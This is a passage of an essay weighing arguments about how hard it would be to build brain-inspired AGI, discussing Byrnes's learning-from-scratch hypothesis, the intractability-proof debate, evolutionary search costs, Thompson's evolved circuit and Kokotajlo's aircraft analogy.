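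Hanson's locks show why even Earth's history is hard to interpret. Suppose many people each have one hour to open all five locks, and you hear only from those who succeed. They will report similar times for all the hard locks, averaging about 0.2 or 0.3 hours each. This is true even of a lock that would normally take a million years, because anyone who ran out of time did not get to report.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. One approach, the Self-Indication Assumption, treats your own existence as evidence for theories that imply more observers like you. If intelligence evolves easily, there are far more such observers, so this approach multiplies the odds of the easy scenario over the hard one by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. That would nearly settle the matter, but for a reason that has little to do with biology. The same assumption also makes you certain that infinitely many observers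 like you exist, if you gave the idea any chance to begin with, and many people find this hard to accept.

Under the other main approach, the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. All of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so you learn nothing from finding the same. You can still learn from features that observers didn't need in order to exist. For example, suppose echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours, and you start out thinking the two possibilities equally likely. Finding echolocation here then makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

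The step from simple nervous systems to fairly complex brains doesn't look like a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ event, because animals outside our own line of ancestry are intelligent too. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use independently. Crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, are also impressively clever.

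The timing of evolution gives a rough limit on the number of very unlikely steps. In Hanson's lock-picking example, the time left after the last lock is, on average, about as long as the time between hard locks. Earth has had about 4.5 billion years and may have somewhat more than a billion habitable years left, which suggests around five hard steps. Hanson calculates that with seven, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom add that probably at most one such step occurred in the 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Timing also counts against very easy evolution, since people would then probably have appeared much sooner.

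These arguments have gaps. Nervous systems evolved only once, so evolving neurons might have taken extraordinary luck. Octopus brains might use algorithms that don't scale up to human level, much as a chess program can beat any human without being a step towards general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence supports the evolutionary argument perhaps moderately under the Self-Sampling Assumption and strongly under the Self-Indication Assumption.

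The observer-selection objection is weaker against brain-inspired AGI than against AI in general. If evolution got extremely lucky, the result is in every human brain, and someone who copies the brain doesn't need to be lucky again. But they still have to find the lucky part and recognise that it matters, which depends on open questions in neuroscience.

### Could engineers rerun evolution?

Engineers could also try to repeat evolution's search on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take. They assumed about 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, then multiplied by ten to include other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would mean running a billion times faster than real time. A very detailed model needs about 10¹⁰ calculations per second for each neuron, so the total is 10²⁵ × 10⁹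 × 10¹⁰ = 10⁴⁴ calculations per second. Cruder models need far fewer, and the low end of the estimate is 10³¹.

The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed 10¹⁶ floating-point operations per second. At the rate of progress then, another century would make supercomputers about 10¹⁵ times faster, which would barely reach the bottom of the range.

Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Larger brains also use more energy, so selection often works against intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, but they had no good way to choose among those figures and doubted that the reduction would be enough. So evolution's success is at best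 evidence that working designs are not too hard to find, and it doesn't give engineers a practical way to find them.

### Is the search intractable in principle?

Some researchers think no method could make the search short enough. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that learning human-like cognition from data is computationally intractable. Roughly, a problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow explosively with its size. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

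In this thought experiment, an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can collect error-free examples of situations and of what people do in them. Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The task is to find a program below some size limit that picks a human-like behaviour a little more often than chance. If 2 of 8 possible behaviours are human-like in some situation, chance is 25%. The margin above chance can shrink as situations get more complex, but not too fast. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time.

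The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. Given examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, you must decide whether some small, efficient program predicts every answer correctly or no program of that size does meaningfully better than tossing a coin. You are promised that one of the two is true.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, test the program it produces on fresh examples, repeat this several times and keep the best program. If that program clearly does better than chance, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one. You would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that no fast learning method exists.

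They also argue that building the mind piece by piece can't help. If engineers could quickly model each capacity and quickly join the models, they would have a fast method for the whole, which the theorem rules out. If this is right, the main way around the slow-search argument fails, because testing parts separately would never produce a human-like system in a reasonable time.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof fails when it moves from human behaviour to Perfect-vs-Chance. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on examples of what people do, whereas the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn from human behaviour perfectly well but fail on those other sources, in which case it couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

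To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human-like cognition" with "recognising the images in ImageNet". The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that learning to classify those images is intractable, yet neural networks do learn to classify them. The same kind of substitution would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that arbitrary data lacks. Someone learning to predict people's chess moves, for instance, can rule out every illegal move. No fast method can learn certain efficiently generated data, such as the outputs of some cryptographic functions, but van Rooij and colleagues did not show that human behaviour resembles such data.

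I think Guerzhoy's reply succeeds. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn from every possible source, but a builder only needs a method that works on one. The argument against building piece by piece also fails, since it assumes that the theorem applies to human cognition. This doesn't prove that AGI is feasible, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. He allows that human behaviour might be intractable to learn, or that nobody might ever find a learning method that suits it.

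A method suits a source of data when it has the right inductive bias, which is a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. For example, suppose two switches control a lamp by an unknown rule. The switches have four settings, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. After you have seen what the lamp does in three settings, two rules remain, and they disagree about the fourth. If all 16 rules are equally likely, no learner can predict the fourth setting better than a coin toss. But if you assume that at most one switch affects the lamp, only six rules are possible, and any three settings are enough to identify the right one.

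*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes more generally that no system can be good at learning everything, and that each is good only at learning the kinds of things its biases suit. Human brains presumably have biases that suit the world people live in, which is one reason to study them. A neuroscientist can also look at how the brain works, whereas Dr. Ingenia sees only what people do. But engineers may find suitable biases without studying the brain.

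### Can AI run the trials?

If AI systems can write the code for experiments and analyse the results, they could raise the number of trials per year, but the gain depends on how much of each trial that work takes up. Suppose researchers spend four days of a ten-day trial writing code and analysing results, and computers spend the other six training the system. If AI does the researchers' part ten times faster, the trial takes 6.4 days, and the laboratory completes about 1.6 times as many trials. Even if the researchers' part took no time, the laboratory would complete only about 1.7 times as many. AI agents can also run many trials at once if there are enough chips. Finding enough is easy for small experiments but much harder for large training runs, each of which can take up a large share of a company's computers.

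Running trials faster also helps little when the search has to cover every combination. In the illustration, ten times as many trials a year would cut 1,049 years to about 105, but two extra questions with four answers each would more than cancel the gain. AI would help more by finding ways to test questions separately or by picking designs that are more likely to work, since either could remove most of the trials.

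Some experiments can go no faster than the biological processes they study. When Francioni and colleagues looked for teaching signals in the cortex, they had to wait for mice to learn a task. AI could help plan an experiment like that and analyse the recordings, but the mice would take just as long to learn.

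## Is the brain's learning method easier to copy than the brain is to understand?

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Steven Byrnes, the main defender of the dispensable-details view, doubts that scientists will soon have a complete account of even the simplest worm's nervous system. But he thinks people might build brain-like AGI within a decade or two because, in his view, a builder has to copy how a brain learns but can ignore most of what an adult brain has learned. His *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* loosely compares the builder's knowledge to knowing how to train a convolutional network. Thousands of engineers can do that, though few could explain what any particular unit in the trained network does.

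If Byrnes is right, many of neuroscience's open questions concern the results of learning, and AGI builders can skip them. This is the strongest reply to the slow-search argument, but it holds only if most of the brain starts out useless and learns, and if the learning method is simple enough to find.

### Learning from scratch

Byrnes sets out the first claim in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, which he revised in January 2026. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its output is at first no more useful to the animal than random output, and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A neural network with random starting weights learns from scratch, and so does a blank flash drive, which holds nothing useful until you write data to it.

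He estimates that over 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. The cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions, make up about 80%, and the cerebellum about 10%. He calls the rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, the Steering Subsystem. It works from birth, and evolution has built specific reactions into it. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to a circuit for running away. The Steering Subsystem also sends rewards and other training signals to the parts that learn.

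Learning from scratch still relies on genes for the learning rule, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. Some lasting changes in the brain don't count as learning from scratch. For example, when a mouse keeps winning fights, a circuit in its hypothalamus changes and makes it more aggressive. That circuit works like a counter in a computer program, and a bigger version of it wouldn't learn anything more.

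### A short rule can produce a complicated result

A basic rule for training a neural network is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A weight's gradient is how fast the network's error rises as that weight increases. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. The same line of code adjusts every weight, even in a network with billions. After training, the network may contain detectors for faces or rules of grammar that no engineer designed. Byrnes argues that the cortex resembles such a network, so a builder needs only the short rule that produced it, not an understanding of the complicated adult cortex that neuroscientists study.

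Byrnes also argues that the brain's learning rule has to be fairly simple because people can learn things that evolution never prepared them for, such as quantum mechanics. A method that relies on general regularities, like "patterns tend to recur" and "things are often composed of other things", could eventually arrive at quantum mechanics. He can't see how an enormously complicated collection of special-purpose tricks could do the same.

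This is a good reason to expect some general learning ability, but it doesn't show how many parts that ability has. Byrnes himself allows that the cortex could contain 50,000 very different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still learn from scratch. Such a cortex would be extremely hard to copy. Learning from scratch therefore shortens the search a lot only if the brain uses few learning methods.

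### Does the whole cortex use one method?

Byrnes believes that the whole cortex uses more or less the same learning method, an idea he calls cortical uniformity and that Ganguli also described. He feels strongly that someone who really understood one area would be well on the way to understanding all of them. The cortex handles vision, hearing, language, planning and movement, and he reasons that a single learning method could do all of these if different areas received different inputs and training signals. Engineers already train transformers to produce text, images, music or robot movements.

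An experiment on ferrets supports him. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes into the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The rerouted cortex developed feature detectors like those in visual cortex, and the animals could use it to see. It worked less well than normal visual cortex, which might reflect real differences between the areas or just damage from the surgery. Some blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes likewise use "visual" cortex to process the echoes.

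The cortex isn't uniform in its anatomy. Most regions have between three and six layers, and some have more. In 2016, Glasser and colleagues mapped 180 distinct areas. Byrnes treats these differences as different settings of one algorithm, and points out that three-layer cortex shades gradually into six-layer cortex. This supports his view because you couldn't gradually turn a list-sorting program into an unrelated program and have a useful program at every step.

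The smooth transition is suggestive, but the brain could also blend two methods in the areas between them. The disagreement affects how long the search would take. In the earlier illustration, builders who tested ten design questions separately needed 40 trials. If each of the 180 areas had its own method, and each method raised ten such questions, they would need 7,200 trials, or more than seven years instead of 15 days. Byrnes says his timeline doesn't depend on uniformity, because researchers can copy the layout of the areas from the neuroscience literature. That works for wiring, which anatomists can see, but the literature doesn't contain an unknown learning rule.

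The complexity might also lie in the signals that train the cortex. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers, but its author has argued since 2016 that evolution probably built many highly specific cost functions, the measures of error or success that different parts of the cortex learn to improve. Areas of the cortex could then run the same learning algorithm and still need different objectives, so copying the algorithm alone would leave out most of the information about what each area should learn.

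### What newborns can and can't show

If the cortex starts out useless, something else must control whatever a newborn does well. Morton and Johnson reported growing evidence in 1991 that newborns' perception and movement depend mainly on structures below the cortex. Blumberg and Adolph (2023) went further, claiming that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains control only gradually during the first year and beyond. They argue that developmental researchers have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces.

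It's hard to get clean evidence from babies about which skills are innate, though. Widely respected books report that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue. Other researchers think babies stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music. And even if a three-month-old has a real skill, she has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn it.

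Some learning may happen before birth, which makes the hypothesis harder to test. A commenter on Byrnes's post with a background in neuroscience noted that neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids experimenters have kept shut. This response seems innate, but Byrnes suggests that the cortex could learn from waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina before an animal can see. According to the same commenter, blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes, and mice with abnormal waves have trouble following moving stripes.

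This is roughly what you would expect if the cortex were learning from the waves, but the waves might also guide a growth process that genes largely specify. The commenter asked whether the brain is supposed to be "randomly initialized" when its first synapses form, when the surplus ones disappear, or at birth. Byrnes instead asked whether a program that did what the cortex does, for the same reasons, would look like one that learns from scratch. That question is clearer and is the one a builder cares about, but nobody can test it until the program exists.

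### Random wiring as evidence

Byrnes's most specific evidence is pattern separation, an arrangement in which a layer of many small neurons mixes its inputs at random. Suppose there are ten input lines and 12,000 small cells, and each cell receives input from three randomly chosen lines and fires only when all three are active. One smell activates lines 1, 2 and 3, and another activates lines 1, 2 and 4. There are 120 possible sets of three lines, so about 100 cells will fire for the first smell and a different 100 or so for the second, which makes the two similar patterns easy to tell apart.

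But nobody can predict which 100 cells will respond to which smell, so evolution can't connect the right cells to a "run away" command. The next layer of neurons has to learn what each cell's activity means. If the brain does this, the parts that receive these signals must learn from scratch, even if it would be useful to have them ready at birth.

The adult human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, and the hippocampus and many areas of the cortex have them too. The best evidence that their connections are random comes from fruit flies, since flies with identical genes have different wiring in the corresponding cells. Byrnes says he isn't sure whether the connections are random in vertebrates. The argument is also weaker for the cortex than for the cerebellum, because not every cortical area has granule cells. A commenter doubted that the connections from the cortex's granule cells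 start out random.

Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from having spent years assuming that these parts of the brain learn from scratch, and continuing to find satisfying explanations of facts in neuroscience and psychology on that assumption. This is some evidence, since a badly wrong assumption would probably have led him to a dead end. But he is judging his own explanations, and a flexible theory can fit many facts.

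### Zador and the case for innate structure

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals learn very quickly because, unlike artificial networks, they are born with highly structured wiring. The genome can't list every connection, so it must encode compact rules for wiring the brain, and Zador suggested that AI researchers look for similar rules. On this view, copying only the brain's learning method would produce a very slow learner.

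Byrnes complains that Zador treats the brain as one thing and doesn't consider that the cortex might differ sharply from the brainstem. A newborn foal that can walk within hours is evidence against the idea that every brain region learns from scratch, but not against Byrnes's view if the brainstem mostly controls the walking. Zador's argument would count against Byrnes's view if the rapid learning relied on prewired content in the cortex.

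The gap between evolved wiring and learning from scratch may be smaller in practice than it sounds. Convolutional networks are designed to detect local patterns that can appear anywhere in an image. This helps them learn from fewer pictures, yet their weights still start out random. Much of what Zador attributes to evolved wiring might likewise be part of the architecture of a system that learns from scratch. If so, builders will need that architecture, which may be hard to find. They could also make up for a worse one with more training, since a machine can take in far more data than a child does, but that takes more money and time.

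Byrnes isn't sure whether his hypothesis is mainstream. He thinks O'Reilly, Jeff Hawkins and many others who model brain circuits would agree with most of it. He expects that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would probably reject the idea that the cortex starts out useless, as would Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model the mind as a probabilistic program. He suspects most neuroscientists have never asked the question in this form.

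### How much can the genome specify?

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. That has to cover the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. Even if all of it described the brain, there would be only one bit for every eight granule cells in the cerebellum, or one for every 16,000 of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, so the genome can't specify an adult's knowledge connection by connection.

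In 2010, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used this kind of calculation to argue that the brain's design is simpler than it looks. He estimated that removing repetition would shrink the genome to about 50 million bytes, that about half of this concerned the brain, and that those 25 million bytes were equivalent to about a million lines of code. PZ Myers, a biologist, replied that Kurzweil had misunderstood what a genome is. Myers compared the genome to data and the program to the whole process of development, in which genes, proteins, cells and their surroundings interact. Without understanding that process, he argued, you can't work out a brain's design from a DNA sequence. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to do so, and had mentioned the genome only to show that a brain's design doesn't need trillions of lines of code.

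Kurzweil's calculation gives an upper limit on how much design information evolution could have stored, which is a problem for the view that genes specify the brain's contents in detail. Byrnes, who has made a similar argument, adds that the limit also covers the cell's machinery, because the genome specifies that too. But genes can be brief partly because physics and chemistry determine much of how the body is built. For instance, a gene lists the parts of a protein, and the protein then folds by itself. An engineer would have to reproduce whatever matters about the result in some other way, which might take more code than the genome does, or much less.

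More importantly, a short answer can be hard to find. A random 16-byte key fits on one line, but it has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. Someone trying a trillion a second would need about 5 billion billion years to find it on average. A telephone directory is much longer and much easier to compile. So a figure of 775 megabytes, or 25, is little help in estimating how long builders will need. As with Hanson's locks, whether they can tell that they are getting closer matters more. Byrnes regards the genome as one of his weaker arguments and puts more weight on uniformity and on people's ability to learn rocket engineering.

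### Would researchers recognise the method?

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who coined the term "whole brain emulation", has become less optimistic about copying without understanding. He used to stress that emulating a brain requires only good scans and knowledge of its basic mechanisms. In an interview he called that view "a bit naïve", because it presumes that researchers collect the right data, convert it correctly and put it into the right model. Each of those steps needs testing, and to check that a simulated hippocampus works like a human one, researchers need a fairly good idea of how a human hippocampus works.

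Koene was talking about emulation, but his point is also a problem for builders who hope to infer the brain's method from what people do. Suppose two programs both factor 91 into 7 × 13, one by trying every possible divisor and the other by a much cleverer technique. You can't tell which is which from their answers to small problems, but the first will be hopelessly slow on a number with hundreds of digits. Similarly, two learning rules might explain a person's performance on simple tasks equally well, and only one of them might scale up to general intelligence.

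Builders can get around this by looking inside the brain, as in the experiments on dendrites and synapses, or by testing a candidate rule at a larger scale. Neither requires a complete account of the brain, so Koene's point doesn't refute Byrnes's case. It does mean that builders can't rely on behaviour alone, and that some candidates will fail only after expensive tests. Byrnes agrees with Koene that understanding is likely to come before emulation. When he discussed the interview, he guessed that emulation was about 100 years away, but he wouldn't rule out AGI that uses the brain's algorithms in 20 or 30 years.

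### Byrnes's three-part timeline

Byrnes divides the project into finding the learning method, building a minimal Steering Subsystem, and turning the design into a trained machine. For the first part, he says researchers might understand the cortex, striatum and cerebellum well enough within 5 years or within 20, or it might take 100. He objects to people who are certain that it can't happen soon.

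*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, also revised in January 2026, covers the other two parts. A builder needs only the functions of the hypothalamus and brainstem that the learning parts require. Byrnes guesses these may include curiosity and a pull towards human speech. He thinks getting them right could take decades of research or "just a couple tries" by a competent researcher. A drive to attend to speech, for instance, needs only a program that can tell speech from other sounds, which already exists.

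He expects the last part, including making the code fast, fixing problems and training the system, to add only a couple of years. This looks optimistic if training is slow. If the machine needs the equivalent of 20 years of experience and runs 20 times faster than a person, each full training run would take a year, and three failed attempts would exceed his estimate. If it ran 1,000 times faster, each run would take about a week.

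He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI, a system far more capable than people, in 5 to 25 years (2031 to 2051), but adds that it might take more than 25 years or less than 5. Announcing the revision in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he joked that he would take bets on "between zero and infinity years". The figures are his personal judgment, not the result of a calculation. His arguments mainly counter reasons to expect centuries of work, and they give much less reason to prefer 15 years to 50.

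### How much work would remain after the first success?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) thinks that once a brain-like system does anything that looks impressive and close to AGI, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. A superintelligence is a system that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. Thirty person-years is a year's work for 30 people.

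He reasons that the brain's essential parts depend on each other. A system that lacks some of them won't do anything that LLMs can't already do, so it won't impress people until its builders have almost finished. He also thinks LLM developers already know about most of the brain's other useful tricks, so adding pieces of a half-finished brain design to an LLM wouldn't help much.

One commenter objected that evolution works in small steps, each of which had to be useful to the animal. If human intelligence took, say, 20 innovations, a system with 12 of them should be worth something. Builders might get a weak or very expensive AGI first and then spend a long time on the remaining eight. The commenter conceded that one innovation might account for most of the benefit. The range of human ability may also be wide, so a system could take years to go from the level of an unskilled worker to that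 of the best scientists.

Another commenter replied that builders don't have to add the parts in the order evolution did. If you copy a modern steam engine piece by piece, the copy may not run until you add the last piece, even though engineers developed the original from simpler engines that did run. Alternatively, rat brains may already use all the important design principles. In that case, a bigger brain still had to evolve a sufficient blood supply, whereas an engineer could enlarge an artificial system by changing one number and buying more chips.

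The steam engine example supports Byrnes's claim about a sudden finish but is evidence against a quick start. If a brain-like system does nothing impressive until almost every part is in place, its builders have little way to tell which parts are right, and the search becomes more like opening the lock with 15 dials. They might still be able to measure progress on small tasks, such as remembering old skills, even if the results impress no one outside the laboratory. The commenter's 20 separately useful innovations would be easier to find one at a time, but they would leave more work to do after the first success.

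## Are the brain's evolved quirks needed for intelligence?

Someone who found out how the brain learns would still have to decide how much of the brain's other machinery to copy. On the dispensable-details view, much of this machinery exists only because of how brains evolved, and a machine can do without it. The view depends partly on the claim that evolution tends to produce complicated mechanisms even where simple ones would work, which has strong support. It also depends on the claim that the complications in the human brain aren't what makes people generally intelligent, which is harder to establish because it could be true of some features and false of others.

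### Evolution as a tinkerer

In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the biologist François Jacob (1977) compared natural selection to a tinkerer, who makes something workable out of whatever is lying around, because it can only modify what animals already have. An engineer, by contrast, plans a product in advance and gets materials and tools made for the purpose. Lungs, for instance, probably began in freshwater fish that swallowed air in stagnant pools and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. Fish whose oesophagus had more surface did better, and pouches in it gradually became lungs.

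What evolution produces depends on the structures it starts with. Octopus eyes and human eyes work in almost the same way, but the light-detecting cells point towards the light in an octopus and away from it in a human. Jacob thought the human brain was also shaped by its starting material. He compared the neocortex, working alongside older structures that control emotions and bodily drives, to a jet engine on an old horse cart. The comparison relied on Paul MacLean's theory that the brain consists of successive evolutionary layers, which neuroscientists have since rejected. Jacob's general point that evolution modifies old parts doesn't depend on that theory.

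In *Kluge*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2008) applied the idea to the mind. A kluge is a clumsy solution that nevertheless works. *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* gives the example of the human spine, which suits an animal that walks on four legs. Marcus's main example in the mind is memory. According to Inlander's review, he contrasts our "contextual" memory with a "postal code" memory like a computer's, which keeps each item at a known address. People find memories through cues, so a growl and a glimpse of claws quickly bring back what they know about predators, but relying on cues also means they often remember things wrongly.

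Marcus's examples show that the mind has flaws, but a flawed part may still do something essential. Retrieving memories by cue works poorly for telephone numbers but works well for recalling relevant experience in unforeseen situations. An AI builder who replaced it with retrieval by address would need another way to find relevant experience.

### Limits on brains that don't apply to machines

An adult's brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, or roughly 20 watts. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, points out that a brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, make moving harder and have trouble fitting through the birth canal. So natural selection favours clever ways to get more out of a small brain, even if a larger and simpler one would be just as capable.

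Wiring takes up space too. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons connected to every other, it would need about 7 × 10²¹ connections, 70 million times as many as it has. Signals are also slow. Thin nerve fibres carry them at about a metre per second, so a message takes 100 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres. If you recognise a face in half a second, and each neuron needs about 5 milliseconds to respond to the one before, the longest chain of steps is about 100. The brain therefore has to do an enormous number of things in parallel, whereas a computer chip can do billions of steps one after another.

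Kokotajlo adds that animals can't simply learn from ten times as much experience, because a longer childhood gives predators more chances to eat them, so it's better for them to be born with some behaviours. Natural selection tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it can keep finding small improvements without extra trials.

A company building AGI could tolerate a lot more waste. In a discussion under *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Steven Byrnes estimated that a machine could use 10,000 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost as much as his local minimum wage. That would be 200 kilowatts, which costs $14 an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. He also thinks the algorithms behind human intelligence may be a poor fit for spiking neurons, and that evolution ran them on spiking neurons because nothing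 else was available.

But some limits may have forced evolution to find abilities that AGI builders also want. An animal with only one short childhood has to learn from few examples, and so would an AGI that needed to pick up a new job quickly.

### The circuit that nobody designed

Byrnes's most striking example of an evolved mechanism is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson designed using artificial evolution, described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). The circuit tells a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, and its output should settle at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

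He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells software can rewire, and let evolution use a 10 × 10 corner of it without a clock. The task would have been trivial with a clock or a few timing components outside the chip. Without them it was hard, because each cell responds within a few nanoseconds while the tones repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. Many people thought it couldn't be done.

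A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible designs. Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. The computer copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 from parents chosen with a preference for high scores, often combining two parents, and made an average of 2.7 random changes to each new string.

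The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 1,400, its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with strange waveforms. Thompson thought the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem absurd to a digital designer. The behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope at generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around 4,100. Thompson ran the experiment for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks and about 250,000 tests.

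In earlier experiments, Thompson scored only whether the output was above or below the chip's threshold between 0 and 1, and evolution made no progress. A score that rewarded small improvements made it possible to find one that worked among 10⁵⁴² possible designs with 250,000 tests.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered by holding their outputs constant. He could do this to all but 32 of the 100 cells (Byrnes says 37) without affecting the behaviour. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, so they must have influenced the rest in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet holding it constant severely impaired the circuit.

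The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked over the 10°C range in which it had evolved. Its output became slightly unsteady when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the design to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

Later tests showed that the circuit was completely inactive while the input was high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, its output correctly reflected how long the input had been high. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips worked. The timing seems to rely on some subtle physical property of the chip that nobody has identified.

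### A complicated mechanism with a simple function

An engineer could do the same job without knowing anything about Thompson's 32 cells. The engineer's circuit could measure the time between one rise of the input and the next, then use one comparison to output 5 volts if the time was below 0.3 milliseconds and 0 volts if it was above.

According to Byrnes, neurons probably have dozens of side effects that evolution sometimes uses. For example, a dendrite acts as a spring if you tug on it. So a brain circuit may work in a way that nobody can explain except by simulating it. But if the circuit does something useful, he thinks people can understand what it does and why that helps, and then write ordinary code to do the same thing. His biological example is the stomatogastric ganglion, whose rhythm he says he could reproduce in a line of Python.

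He is most confident about the neocortex. He thinks its job is to learn patterns, build a predictive model and choose actions that bring rewards, so any trick it uses must help with that job in some explainable way. He is much less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem, where an instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 common situations and harmed them in another 499. Evolution would keep that instinct, but there would be no neat explanation of what it computes.

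He therefore claims that the main principles of human intelligence should be much easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. Any detail of the worm might be an accident, or might help it survive something that happens once every five generations. Human intelligence is a known set of abilities, such as holding conversations and inventing technology, so researchers can tell which details contribute to it.

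The argument's weak point is its assumption that a useful function must be simple. A circuit with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible input combinations. If the best responses to them follow no rule, even the shortest program would be roughly a table with a million entries. People's ability to learn things like quantum mechanics suggests that the cortex doesn't rely on such tables, but nobody knows how many principles it uses instead. Byrnes thinks researchers already vaguely understand how the cortex produces intelligence, but he calls this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

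### Birds, aircraft and the missing theory

Kokotajlo's essay makes a related argument against the common forecast that powerful AI is far away because AI lacks some property of the brain. He imagines someone in the late 1800s making the same kind of forecast about aircraft by pointing to birds. Birds flap, soar for long distances without flapping, steer without crashing and regrow their feathers. Nobody then could explain all of this or build a machine that did it, but the first aircraft were close.

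He argues that evolved things look complicated and mysterious whether or not a simple design would work, so the brain's complexity is almost no evidence either way. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a large, simple network is enough for AGI, and that the human brain would look complicated with 99% probability if it is enough and 100% if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, seeing that the brain looks complicated lowers your 50% to only 49.7%.

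Kokotajlo also collected data on engines, whose power for a given weight improved over time. Powered flight arrived at about the time they matched bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, while engines determined the decade in which it was invented. With engines 100 times as powerful, very crude designs would have flown. Similarly, he thinks it gets easier to find an AI design that works as networks get larger and train for longer. But making a design larger won't necessarily make it work, just as a better engine wouldn't have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine fly.

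Kokotajlo accepted that a missing property can be evidence that powerful AI is far away, but only if the property is necessary and engineers are unlikely to get it soon after their networks match the brain in size and training. He sketched how someone might argue this for learning from few examples. If an AI learned to run a company much more slowly than a person does, it would make expensive mistakes and might be out of date by the time it was good at the job. If decades of research also haven't solved the problem and larger networks narrow the gap only slowly, the property meets both conditions. He thought this was a good argument but hadn't checked its premises, and he suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly about energy efficiency or flight control.

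The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* raises three objections to comparing AI with aircraft. The Wright brothers did study how birds flew. Aircraft designers weren't trying to match birds, whereas AGI researchers are trying to match people. Engineers could depart from the design of birds only because they had physics that applied to both birds and machines, and there is no such theory of intelligence.

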